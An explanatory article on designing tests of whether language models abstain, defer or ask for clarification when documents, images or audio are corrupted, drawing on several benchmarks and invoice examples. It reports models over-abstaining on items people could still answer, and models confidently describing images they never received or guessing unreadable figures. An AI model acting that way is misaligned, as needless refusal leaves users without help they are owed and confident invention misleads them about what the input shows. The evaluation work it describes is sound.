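# Testing whether language models abstain and defer appropriately when their input is corrupted

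## What abstention, deferral and input corruption are

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a text or answer questions about it. Firms and public bodies use these models to read invoices, medical notes, contracts and letters. Much of this material is damaged. People mistype, scanners confuse one letter with another, pages go missing, and two documents in the same file contradict each other. A careful reader can work around a lot of this damage, but sometimes it has destroyed the one piece of information that the question asks for, and then the model should hold back from answering. A test has to check that the model still answers when that information has survived and holds back when it has been lost.

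Suppose a bookkeeping system asks a model how much the firm owes a supplier. One invoice reads "Totl amuont deu: €1,480.00, payabel wihtin 30 dasy". Another is spelled correctly, but a blot covers one digit of the total, leaving "Total amount due: €1,4?0.00", and the digit can't be worked out from the rest of the page. The model should answer €1,480.00 for the misspelled invoice, but several responses are acceptable for the blotted one.

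A model can abstain by declining to give a definite answer, for instance by replying that the scan does not show the full total. It can defer by passing the decision to a person or another system, which takes additional resources, here a few minutes of a clerk's time. Or it can ask for clarification, keeping the task but requesting what is missing, perhaps a sharper scan. A clarifying question leaves the original question unanswered, so it counts as an abstention in a simple count of answers.

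Models also refuse requests for safety reasons. A model asked to forge an invoice may reply "I can't help with that", and a model that cannot read a smudged page could give the same reply. A safety refusal, however, depends on the harm an answer might do, and the request may be legible. Tests with corrupted input cover abstention, deferral and clarification, but not safety refusals.

Research papers often define abstention more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on abstention in language models, defines it as refusing to answer a query and includes refusals over potential harm. The survey lists five kinds of abstaining reply: a statement that the model cannot assist, a challenge to the question itself, a summary of several views that favors none, a cautious answer with a disclaimer because of a perceived risk, and a refusal for lack of knowledge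 or certainty. Someone testing a model on damaged invoices will mostly see the last kind. A reply that says only "cannot assist" is hard to interpret, because either the blot on the invoice or a safety rule could have caused it.

Wen and colleagues also recognise partial abstention, such as when a model says it cannot tell but still offers a guess. They do not count it as abstention when a model ignores or reframes the question. For example, a model that reports the invoice number when the user asked for the total has failed to follow the instruction.

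### Damage to the input and loss of the answer

Input corruption is any damage to what the model receives: deletion, replacement of one piece of text by another, contradiction, irrelevant material, or noise such as typing errors. A corruption family is a group of corruptions that come from the same kind of process, such as typing or scanning. Severity is how strongly the tester applies a corruption, on a scale fixed before the test. These terms describe only the input, so anyone can count the misspellings on an invoice without knowing what the reader wants from it.

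Whether a question is answerable depends on the input. A reader of the blotted invoice can't tell how much the firm owes, but can still tell who sent the bill and whether the total exceeds €1,000, though not whether it exceeds €1,450. If the page also had three legible line items and the tax, the reader could add them up to get the total, even with the blot still there. Each test item is therefore a pair of one question and one input. An item is answerable if a careful reader can still establish the correct answer from the input as the model receives it. It doesn't become answerable because the tester has the clean original and knows that the digit was an 8.

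Since the two properties can vary separately, there are four combinations, and a test set that contains all of them has a four-cell design.

| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Intact invoice; the question asks for the total | Intact invoice; the question asks for a delivery date that the invoice does not give |
| Noisy input | Misspelled invoice with a legible total; the question asks for the total | Invoice with a blotted digit; the question asks for the total |

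A test that used only intact invoices with a legible total and blotted invoices without one would give a perfect score to a model that simply abstains whenever it detects damage. In the other two combinations, that model would wrongly abstain on the misspelled invoice, whose total is still legible, and it would have no cue to abstain when asked for the delivery date missing from the intact invoice, so it might invent one. A model that always answers would do well on both legible totals and badly on both questions that have no answer.

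Earlier work gives some reason to expect models to confuse damage with unanswerability. The survey by Wen and colleagues describes work by Neeman and colleagues (2023), who trained models to respond "unanswerable" when the accompanying document was empty or randomly chosen. In such examples, damaged input and a missing answer always occur together, so a model could learn to respond to either one. The survey also cites Cheng and colleagues and Brahman and colleagues, who found that training on examples of abstention can make models more conservative and increase wrongful refusals. Neither finding specifically concerns typing errors or blots, so a test would have to measure how far the confusion extends to them. Building the test's four cells so that they differ only in damage and answerability is a separate task.

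### Answering only above a threshold

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes unanswerable questions from those a particular model should abstain on. A question is unanswerable if no system or person could infer the answer from the given passage. In selective prediction, a model should abstain when it would answer wrongly if forced to answer. No reader can recover a blotted digit, but a misspelled invoice might be unreadable only to a weak reader.

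In selective prediction, a system produces an answer and a confidence score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the user sees the answer; otherwise, the system abstains or defers. Kamath and colleagues trace the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. In 1970, Chow published the classic analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. A recogniser that rejects more of its doubtful cases makes fewer errors, but it also rejects some cases that it would have got right. Chow showed that the best rule is to reject a case whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold, and that the threshold should depend on how harmful errors and rejections are.

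Coverage and selective risk describe where a system sits on this trade-off. Coverage is the share of all items that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too.

Suppose that a batch holds 100 invoices, of which 20 have an unreadable digit and another 20 are heavily misspelled but still legible. An ideal system answers the 80 legible invoices correctly and abstains on the rest, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is zero. A second system abstains on the misspelled invoices and guesses the unreadable digits. Its coverage is also 80%, but with ten possible digits it will guess wrong about 18 times in 20, so its selective risk is about 22%. A third system abstains on both the unreadable and the misspelled invoices. Its selective risk is zero, like the ideal system's, and the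 only sign of a problem is its coverage of 60%.

Coverage of 60% is ambiguous on its own, because it would be right for a batch in which 40 of 100 totals were unreadable. To interpret it, testers need to know which items were answerable, so they also report abstention recall, the share of unanswerable items on which the model abstains or defers, and the over-abstention rate, the share of answerable items on which it does so. The system that turned away every damaged item has an abstention recall of 100% and an over-abstention rate of 25%.

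Kamath and colleagues show how far real systems can fall short of ideal abstention. They trained BERT, a small language model by present standards, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of such questions and questions from other sources, such as news articles and trivia. Every question had an answer in its passage, so any need to abstain came from the model's limitations rather than from missing information. When they used the model's own probabilities as its confidence and allowed a selective risk of 20%, it could answer 48% of the questions. A separate program trained to predict the model's mistakes raised this to 56%. A perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones would have allowed 75%. The gap was wider at a selective risk of 10%, where the figures were 21%, 29% and 67%.

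Those ceilings imply that the model would have got about 60% of the questions right if it had answered all of them, so much of the loss came from its failure to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It was especially overconfident on unfamiliar questions. These results are too old to show how current models behave, but such overconfidence matters for corrupted input, which is also often unlike what a model saw in training. Kamath and colleagues reject abstaining on all unfamiliar questions as too conservative, since models answer a fair share of them correctly.

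Selective prediction and the careful-reader standard can disagree about whether a model should have abstained. Suppose a weak model abstains because it cannot make sense of "Totl amuont deu" on an invoice. Selective prediction counts this as a success because the model avoided an error. The careful-reader standard counts it as over-abstention because a careful reader could still have found the total. Both judgements seem right, but for different purposes. Someone deploying that model should be glad that it abstained, while someone choosing between models should prefer one that can read the invoice.

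### The query, the model and human values

Wen and colleagues combine both grounds for abstaining in one framework and add a third. The query perspective concerns whether the input can be answered at all, and the model-knowledge perspective concerns whether this model is likely to be right. The third, the human-values perspective, covers safety, privacy, fairness and requests for the model's personal opinions.

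In the formal version, the designer of a system supplies three scores between 0 and 1: *a* for how answerable the query is, *c* for how confident the model is in its response, and *h* for how well the query and the response accord with human values. If any score is 0, the system abstains fully. If all of them are 1, it returns its answer. Otherwise, it combines the scores into a degree of abstention using a function *M* that the designer also chooses, such as a weighted average, a logical rule or a set of thresholds.

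For the blotted invoice *a* is 0, so the system should abstain however confident the model is. A rule based on confidence alone would let through an invented digit if the model were confident in it, and Wen and colleagues note that answerability is difficult to capture through confidence. For the misspelled invoice *a* is 1, so the decision depends on *c*. Using only harmless test material keeps *h* at 1, which removes most of the uncertainty about why a model declined.

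Under the query perspective of their framework, Wen and colleagues say that a system should abstain when the query is ambiguous or incomplete, when the context is irrelevant or insufficient, and when sources of knowledge conflict. Read literally, this makes some kinds of corruption sufficient grounds for abstaining, even when the input still contains the answer. For example, an invoice with an advertising leaflet stapled to it contains plenty of irrelevant context but still shows its total. The framework also doesn't cover who takes over after the model abstains, so deferral and its drawbacks need separate treatment.

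### What developers ask of their models

Developers of large models publish documents that set out how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents this version as a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Another is honesty and transparency, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be transparent about what they know and do not know. An earlier revision, dated 18 August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

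According to Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that receives an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. It may also proceed on an assumption. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model can rely on priorities the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

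According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the new Spec gives the example of a model that may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but must still stop if there are certain problems with the bank details. General permission to act therefore does not cover every doubt about a document.

Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), was first published in January and bears more directly on needless abstention. In it, Anthropic asks for substantive help and rejects help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind. Anthropic also asks for honesty, and Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the qualities that this includes. A confidence threshold is meaningful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as its stated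 confidence implies.

These documents give a tester general direction but hardly a marking scheme. The tester still has to decide, for example, whether a half-legible 8 counts as an 8. Most of the guidance on unclear requests is about what a person wants, whereas the bookkeeper with the blotted invoice makes a clear request but lacks the evidence needed to answer it. Anthropic says that it generally prefers judgement to strict rules, and that this sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have overdetermined answers and give little help with difficult cases. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

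## Deciding which corrupted inputs still deserve an answer

A test can mark an abstention right or wrong only if every item already has a label, answerable or unanswerable. Labelling is easy when a blot covers a whole digit, but most damage is less clear-cut. Two clerks may disagree about a half-legible 8, or an obscured total may also appear in a covering letter that nobody checked. A tester can ask people what each damaged input still supports, remove one known fact from an intact input, or damage the input in steps and record when a model's answers fail. These methods can give the same item different labels, and a wrong label can penalize a correct answer. A model that reads the total correctly from the covering letter would lose a mark for failing to abstain if the item were labelled unanswerable.

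### Asking people what the evidence supports

The most direct way to decide is to ask careful readers. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) did this for models that take in video, sound and text together. Its test, OMD-Bench, uses 27 subjects, such as a barking dog, thunder and a ticking clock. In a preliminary check, people recognised the subjects from any single channel between 93% and 96% of the time. No channel was much easier than the others, so losing the video should impair a person's recognition about as much as losing the text.

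The annotators wrote 255 questions that require recognising the subject and knowing a fact about it, for instance that a guitar has six strings. Each question has five options: the right answer, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and an option to abstain. The testers corrupt a channel by replacing it with material about a different subject. Each of the three channels can be intact or replaced, which gives eight conditions and 2,040 items. Al Nazi and colleagues built the set twice, once with real recordings and once with synthetic video and sound, making 4,080 items in total.

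Two annotators labelled each item independently. For each channel, they picked the subject it showed from the list of 27, then looked up the matching option in an answer key. They did not need to know anything about typewriters or trains, so they could not mistake gaps in their own knowledge for missing evidence. The correct answer was the option supported by more channels than any other. If the channels tied or contradicted each other, the correct response was to abstain. A third annotator settled disagreements by majority vote.

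By these labels, abstention was never right when at most one channel had been replaced. It was right for 1.2% of the synthetic items and 1.8% of the real ones with two channels replaced, and for about 98% of both with all three replaced. The models did not come close to matching this pattern. The table shows how often people and some of the ten models abstained on the synthetic items.

| | Two channels replaced | All three replaced | Two replaced, with step-by-step reasoning | All three replaced, with step-by-step reasoning |
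|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.2% | 97.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 81.4% | 24.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.4% | 70.2% | 12.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 22.6% | 61.0% | 28.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20.0% | 59.6% | 17.5% | 56.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 4.7% | 12.7% |

When two channels are replaced, these figures approximate the over-abstention rate, and when all three are replaced, they approximate abstention recall. Gemini 2.0 had the best recall but abstained on over two fifths of the items that people could answer. VideoLLaMA2 rarely abstained. Some of the missed abstentions were strange. For example, one model given three unrelated channels read a passage about the horse Black Beauty and concluded that the subject was a cat.

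Over-abstention depended heavily on which channel was intact. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy on the synthetic items was 79.6% when only the text was intact, 68.7% when only the video was, and 36.4% when only the sound was. People abstained on 2.75% of the sound-only items. Without human labels, a tester might have concluded that those items could not be answered from sound alone.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, had mixed effects. It made Gemini 2.0 abstain less when two channels were replaced, which was an improvement, but also when three were replaced, which was a serious loss. Al Nazi and colleagues report that it improved abstention for eight of the ten models, as measured by their calibration score, but the average gain was only 0.8 percentage points. Chain-of-thought prompting also raised confidence to nearly 100% at every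 level of corruption in six of the eight models with usable confidence data.

The human labels for items with two replaced channels are somewhat suspect. Suppose the video shows a dog, the sound is a bell and the text describes a piano. A reader who doesn't know which channel the testers left alone has no obvious reason to prefer the dog, yet the annotators nearly always labelled such items answerable. Al Nazi and colleagues explain that the one intact channel is typically enough. The answer options probably help, because the answer about the dog may be the only one that fits any channel. But if the testers had picked the wrong options at random, a replacement subject would match one of them in roughly a fifth of the items, and under the annotators' own rule the model should then abstain. Either the testers avoided such clashes or the annotators applied the rule loosely.

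When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the answer options and had two Qwen models reply freely, accuracy with two channels replaced fell from about 66% to about 6%. They take this to show how much the models had relied on the options. Many of these items may also have become unanswerable, because nothing then indicated which of three subjects the question was about. A label applies only to the exact prompt that the annotators judged, including any options, so a tester who changes the format should label the items again.

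Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The 27 subjects leave out anything abstract or hard to recognise, the material is in English and leans on Western culture, and the written descriptions may be richer than the other channels. GPT-4o-mini received a text description of the sound instead of the sound. The most important limit for damaged documents is that replacing a whole channel creates an obvious conflict, so the results may not apply to partial damage such as background noise. Newer models have also overtaken several of those tested.

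Human judgement is also slow, since reading 4,080 items twice takes 8,160 readings before any disagreements are resolved. *Sufficient Context* (2024) therefore tried a model as the labeller and found, in a check of only 115 items, that Gemini 1.5 Pro could accurately judge whether a text was sufficient to answer a question. In an example from *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a model judged the same passage on Metallica's earnings from a 2004 tour insufficient in one run and sufficient in another. A model can label the obvious cases, but people should judge items whose label changes between runs.

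### Removing one known fact

A tester who deletes one fact from an intact page knows what is missing, whereas annotators looking at a damaged page have to work it out. The intact page also serves as an answerable control that differs only in that fact, so a change in the model's behaviour is easier to trace to the deletion.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026) applied this method to translation puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle lists phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations and then asks for translations of new phrases. Solvers need no outside knowledge of the language. *Load-Bearing Context* used 53 puzzles in 52 languages, with an average of 16 example phrases each. Every puzzle had two altered copies, one missing a random example and the other missing the example whose loss should do the most damage.

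They find this example with a Question Damage Score, which counts, for each example, the questions that need a word found in no other example. A question needs a word if it appears in the question's text or official answer. If every example in a puzzle scores zero, they call the puzzle robust, because by this measure no single deletion can make a question unanswerable. Otherwise they call it fragile. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 were fragile and seven were robust. Some deletions do no damage. In a puzzle on Abawiri, a language of New Guinea, for instance, a solver can lose the line for "the child's earth" because other lines contain the same words and the same way of marking possession.

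A more harmful deletion comes from a puzzle on Pali, an ancient language related to Sanskrit. Only one example sentence, which means "The philosopher is enlightened", contains the word *hoti* ("is"). One question is to translate *rājo gāmassa devo hoti* into English, and another is to translate "The meaning of the world is god" into Pali. Both questions count as unanswerable under the score once the example is deleted.

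A determined solver could probably still answer them. The sheet gives the words for king, village and god, and other examples show that *-ssa* marks a possessor and that singular verbs end in *-ti*. The solver can then read the first question as "king", "village's", "god" and an unknown verb, which is most naturally guessed to be "is". That verb is *hoti*, which the solver can then use in the second question. The score misses this route because it counts only the copies of a word that survive in the examples, and this copy is in another question. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.88 on the Pali puzzle both before and after the deletion. That is seven of the eight questions right, so it must have correctly answered at least one of the two that were supposedly unanswerable.

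A solver can also recover some answers from parts of words. Permyak, a language spoken in Russia, builds long words from a stem and several endings. *Purtnis* means "their knife" and *purtəla* means "for the sake of my knife", so the stem for "knife" survives if either line is deleted, even though each whole word occurs only once. Majmudar and Filatova concede that such puzzles may count as fragile under their score even when a solver could recover the answer. The score also does not account for grammatical endings or word order, so it may stay at zero when a deletion removes the only example of a rule and makes a question unanswerable.

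As a cross-check, Majmudar and Filatova gave three models each original puzzle, its answers and the altered copy, and asked whether the answers still held. Of the 46 fragile puzzles, each with its most damaging deletion made, Gemini 3 Flash classified 33 as unsolvable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 28 and GPT-5.4 classified 23. They decided against using human experts, partly because someone who already knows a language can't easily tell what can be worked out from the puzzle alone. That objection is much weaker for ordinary documents, since a clerk doesn't already know what a stranger's invoice says.

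The same models rarely abstained when solving the puzzles, although the prompt told them to answer "N/A" if a question could not be solved. Across 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on two, Gemini on six and Claude on 30. After subtracting abstentions that also occurred on the original puzzles, the counts were zero, two and 21. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so its abstentions did not track the damage. Some of the questions were probably still answerable, so the low counts do not necessarily show that the models failed to abstain when they should have. Counting by puzzle is also crude, because a deletion usually leaves most of a puzzle's questions intact. Labeling each question as answerable or not would show whether the models abstained on the right ones.

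An answer in a corrupted office file most often survives because the file repeats it. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) studied systems that search a collection and answer from the passages they find. The evidence is usually labeled sufficient only if the search found a passage already marked as relevant, but another passage may contain the same fact. Under this labeling, some models seemed to refuse less often when the search had missed the marked passage than when it had found it. When the label instead depended on what the retrieved passages contained, the models' own estimates of answerability turned out to be better than they had seemed under the usual label.

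Even after heavy deletion, someone still needs to check that the question can't be answered. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) made questions about long documents unanswerable by hiding half of the evidence pages and cropping the rest, or by corrupting most of the numbers on a page. Corrupting most of the numbers may still leave the one the question needs, so the method also removes random words to be safer. This makes the "unanswerable" label more likely to be right, but it also makes the page look much worse than the answerable version, so a model could score well by abstaining on pages that look damaged. It is better to delete only the needed fact and search the rest of the file for other ways to reach it. On an invoice, that means checking whether the missing total can be calculated from the line items and tax. A reader who has never seen the original should then try to answer the question.

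Artificial problems avoid much of this uncertainty. TreeCut, a set of arithmetic word problems that Majmudar and Filatova discuss, builds each problem from a diagram of quantities and the relations between them. Removing a relation on the path to the answer provably makes the problem unsolvable. Real documents have no such diagram, but a tester who generates invoices from a template can record which figures determine which others.

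### Damaging the input step by step

Blur and noise destroy information gradually, so the tester has to decide at what severity the input no longer contains enough information to answer the question. Testers may be tempted to set that threshold where a model's accuracy drops sharply.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tried this with retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, photographs of skin lesions, and radiology scans with yes-or-no questions. They added noise or blur at 15 severity levels, from 0 (clean) to 14 (completely black). Of the three models they started with, only MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, gave enough confident, correct answers on clean images. The other two mostly answered without confidence, abstained on everything or kept choosing the same option. The researchers kept 730 cases that MedGemma had answered correctly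 and with little uncertainty on the clean image, so any failure appeared only after the image was corrupted.

Hao and Floresca define the breaking threshold as the first severity at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to what a model could get by always choosing the most common answer in the sample. That strategy would get 50% on the yes-or-no questions, which are split equally between yes and no, 25% on the retinal grades and 18.5% on the skin lesions. The breaking threshold is a level of damage to the input, unlike the confidence threshold below which a system abstains. Hao and Floresca then counted how often MedGemma still gave a definite answer at that severity.

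| Images | Damage | Breaking severity | Still answering | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Noise | 4 | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| Retina | Blur | 7 | 16.0% | 7.4% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 3 | 100% | 36.4% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 5 | 100% | 35.0% |
| Radiology | Noise | 8 | 84.4% | 67.2% |
| Radiology | Blur | 7 | 86.7% | 67.2% |

Hao and Floresca call continued answering at the threshold a "mirage", whether the answer is right or wrong. But they also say that the threshold does not show that the visual evidence has disappeared, so the table's figures of 16% to 100% for MedGemma should not be read as how often it answers without evidence. The last column shows that at the breaking severity, MedGemma still got 67.2% of the radiology questions right, well above the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. Its accuracy had crossed the threshold only because correct answers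 given with less confidence no longer counted.

A threshold taken from accuracy depends on the model as well as the image. A radiologist might still see a fracture in an image too noisy for MedGemma, and a stronger model would start to fail at a higher severity on the same images. If testers labelled everything past the threshold unanswerable, the labels would change with the model, and a weak model would get credit for abstaining on images that a careful reader can still interpret. The threshold also summarises a whole group of cases, though individual cases fail at different severities. On the skin lesions with noise, the middle half of the cases first went wrong between severity 2 and 4, so a single cut-off at 3 would be wrong for many of them.

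The results also depend on choices unrelated to the images. For blurred retinal images, calculating the share of the most common answer from all of MedGemma's confident, correct cases instead of the balanced sample lowered the breaking severity from 7 to 5 and raised the rate of continued answering from 16.0% to 71.9%. At the original severity of 7, reversing the order of the answer options raised that rate to 83.2%. When a black image replaced the retinal image, MedGemma always abstained if the abstention option came last and never abstained if it came first or in the middle.

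A correct answer does not prove that the corrupted image still contains the evidence needed to answer. MedGemma answered 37 of the 128 radiology questions correctly at every noise level, including the black image. The right answer to 34 of them was "No", which was also MedGemma's usual reply to a black image. For the skin lesions, it gave the same diagnosis for all 346 black images, so it was right about the 64 patients who had that condition.

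Damaging images in steps is still useful for finding the range that people should inspect. A tester could run a model over all the levels to see roughly where its answers begin to change, then show images from around that range to qualified readers. The readers should see the most damaged version first, because it is hard to forget what a clearer one showed. The first level at which they can answer becomes that item's boundary, which stays the same when a new model is tested.

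### Checking whether the question gives the answer away

A model that answers correctly about a black image must be getting the answer from something other than the image. Before the test begins, the tester looks for this with a question-only check, giving the model the question and any answer options without the evidence and seeing whether it does better than chance.

Many questions in tests with images can be guessed without the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) put questions from six widely used test sets to four leading models without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. On every set, the text alone contributed more to the models' accuracy than adding the images did. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that for 46.1% of questions, at least one of five models could answer correctly without the image. Some of that will be luck, since five models have more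 chances to guess correctly than one. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the subject area.

Text-only tests have the same problem. When Majmudar and Filatova removed every example from their puzzles, the three models still scored between 0.15 and 0.27, or 37% to 48% of their scores with all the examples. The puzzles include Welsh, Turkish and Old English, which were almost certainly in the models' training data, and the official answers are published. A correct answer after a deletion may therefore come from what the model learned in training.

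Hao and Floresca use a finer version of the check, based on a score from *Mirage Probes* (2026). The model gets the answer options without the image, once with the real question and once with only "What is the answer?" The score is the log probability of the correct option in the first case minus its log probability in the second, so a positive score means that the question's wording points towards the answer. The radiology questions averaged 1.84, which corresponds to making the correct option about six times as probable. Questions with higher scores were also more likely to be ones MedGemma got right with the clean image, and to get a definite answer at the breaking severity.

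An item that fails the check can still be unanswerable. Suppose a blot hides the payment term on an invoice. A model that always answers "30 days" will often be right, but a careful reader should abstain because the page does not establish the term. The item's label is therefore still correct, but the item is a poor test of whether the model can read. The tester can drop such items, report them separately, or change the hidden fact before corrupting the page. If the original invoice gives 17 days, "30 days" will be wrong. The same change helps with answerable items, because a model that answers "30 days" when the page has "30 dasy" may have either read the term or guessed it.

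Running the check several times with the options in different orders guards against lucky guesses. On the same 120 clean radiology items, MedGemma answered "No" to 65.8% in one order and "Yes" to 77.5% in the reverse order. Any item the tester removes should be removed for every model in the comparison. Otherwise each model would be tested on a different set of items, determined by its own guesses.

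### Items on which readers disagree

Even careful readers will disagree on some items. OMD-Bench sent 5.2% of its real items and 2.0% of its synthetic items to a third annotator. The first two annotators agreed on the other 94.8% of real items, but most items were easy, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement. A tester should report both raw agreement and kappa.

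Good instructions prevent some of the disagreement. *Twin Worlds* (2026) had three people judge whether a text contained enough information to answer a question, without using outside knowledge. Without that rule, someone who knows the answer may call the text sufficient when it isn't. Agreement among the three was higher, with a kappa of 0.78.

A majority vote is a simple way to settle the items that remain in dispute, but it discards the fact that they were hard. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test with questions about first-person videos, used a more careful procedure. When two annotators gave conflicting answers, a senior expert decided whether one of them had made a mistake or the video did not settle the question. If the expert could not resolve the disagreement, the item counted as one where the model should abstain.

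That default makes sense for a system that pays bills, where a wrong payment costs more than a clerk's time. It is less fair in a test, because it fills the unanswerable group with borderline items that a careful reader might get right, and the models best at reading corrupted input will lose marks for answering them. It seems better to keep disputed items in a separate group, publish the annotators' votes, and exclude the group from abstention recall and the over-abstention rate. Deferral is a reasonable response to most of these items, and each model's deferral rate on them is worth recording.

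Annotators should record their answer as well as their verdict on whether the input is answerable. If one annotator reads a smudged digit on an invoice as an 8 and another reads it as a 3, both will mark the item answerable, and their verdicts will agree even though the correct digit probably can't be recovered.

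## Building the corrupted test set

A tester builds the test set by damaging copies of intact documents. The tester chooses corruption families and source items that models answer correctly when the input is clean, sets the severity, fills the four cells, checks the quality, and works out how many items the results need. A mistake at any of these steps can later look like a failing of the model. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) documents nearly the whole process for text, so it is a useful example to follow closely.

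### Starting from items that models can answer

If a model gets a question wrong from an intact document, its failure on a damaged copy reveals little about the effect of the damage. The first RefusalBench set, RefusalBench-NQ, uses questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries paired with Wikipedia passages. Muhamed and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that all their leading models answered correctly from the intact passage, then drew 100 of them at random. For the second set, RefusalBench-GaRAGe, they drew 20 questions from each of five fields, including health and finance. People had confirmed that these questions were answerable, and leading models had answered them fully from the relevant passages. Each question in the second set comes with ten passages, of which at most five are relevant.

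The questions that every model gets right include some whose answers the models have memorized, so the question-only check should come right after this filter. Models can also get a question right by luck, since their answers can vary between runs. Requiring a correct answer on three or four runs removes most of these questions.

The tester should also run the intact originals again with the final test prompt. A prompt that lists reasons for refusing may lead a model to abstain even on an intact page, and without that run the tester would wrongly attribute those abstentions to the corruption.

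### Choosing the corruption families

A model that copes with misspellings may still fail when a page is missing, so the test set needs several families of corruption. The table gives the real process behind each family, with one example that leaves the answer intact and one that destroys it. The question in every example is how much the firm owes.

| Family | Real process | Answer survives | Answer is lost |
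|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Someone types in a hurry | "Totl amuont deu: €1,480.00" | "Total due: €1,4i0.00"; the I key touches both 8 and 9 |
| Text-scanning errors | Software turns a picture of a page into text | "lnvoice tota1: €1,48O.00" | "Invoice total: €1,4■0.00" |
| Speech-recognition errors | Software transcribes a phone call | "The in voice comes to fourteen hundred and eighty euros" | "The invoice comes to fourteen hundred and [inaudible] euros" |
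| Deletion and truncation | A page goes missing, or a system cuts off a long file | The page with the delivery terms is missing | The file ends just before the total |
| Contradiction | Two versions of a document stay on file | The versions give different phone numbers | The versions give different totals, and neither has a date |
| Irrelevant passages | A search returns the wrong documents along with the right one | A leaflet comes with the invoice | The search finds only other suppliers' invoices |
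| Image noise and blur | Someone photographs the page in poor light | The picture is grainy but every digit is legible | A 3 and an 8 look the same |

Typing and scanning errors often produce strings that are not words, so the damage is easy to see. Speech-recognition software usually outputs real words, so its mistakes can read fluently. If it writes "fifteen" where the caller said "fifty", the transcript gives a definite but wrong figure. The item is strictly unanswerable because nobody could establish the correct answer from that transcript, but readers would have no sign that they should abstain. The same thing happens when a typing error turns €1,480 into €1,430. Such items unfairly lower every model's abstention recall. The tester can drop them or include a clue, such as a later line in which the caller repeats the correct amount.

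Results from software tools can be damaged in the same ways. A search of the accounts might return only the first 50 of 200 payments, or an empty list because the connection failed. Without an error message, that empty list is identical to the result for a supplier who was never paid. The test item again needs some sign of the failure, such as a line above the partial list giving the true count of 200.

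Irrelevant passages can mislead a model. In RefusalBench-GaRAGe, Muhamed and colleagues found cases where a passage about a "charging foul" in sport led models to misread a question about credit charges, although other passages made the meaning clear. A tester should therefore include some irrelevant passages that share words with the question. If the question is about an invoice, for example, last year's invoice from the same supplier is much harder to ignore than a leaflet about garden furniture.

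### Missing attachments

The simplest deletion removes a whole attachment, as when an upload fails or someone forgets to add the file. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from 1,116 science questions and gave the remaining text to 28 models. The models pointed out that visual evidence was missing and withheld a definite answer in only 9.2% of the 31,248 attempts. This figure doesn't count empty replies or generic refusals, so it somewhat understates how often the models abstained. Some questions may also have been answerable from the text alone, which would make the figure an imperfect measure of abstention recall. Even so, the models probably answered in most attempts when they should have abstained.

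*MIRAGE* runs the equivalent test with Phantom-0, a set of visual questions without their images. It measures how often models confidently describe an image they never received. For most models, this rate reached 90% to 100%. A user who forgot to attach a photograph would get no hint of the mistake from such a reply.

Wrong attachments are worth including alongside missing ones, because a model could pass every missing-file item just by checking whether a file is there. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) included 300 items with no image, 300 with no instruction, and 300 with an image unrelated to the question. In one case, a question about the base of the skull came with a geometry diagram. GPT-5.2 answered it confidently and wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the mismatch and requested clarification.

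For the bookkeeping system, the tester could use four versions of each failure: no file, an empty file, another supplier's invoice, and an error message in place of the file. Some items should stay answerable. If the supplier's email says "we enclose our invoice for €1,480.00" but the invoice is missing, the model should still report the amount the supplier is asking for.

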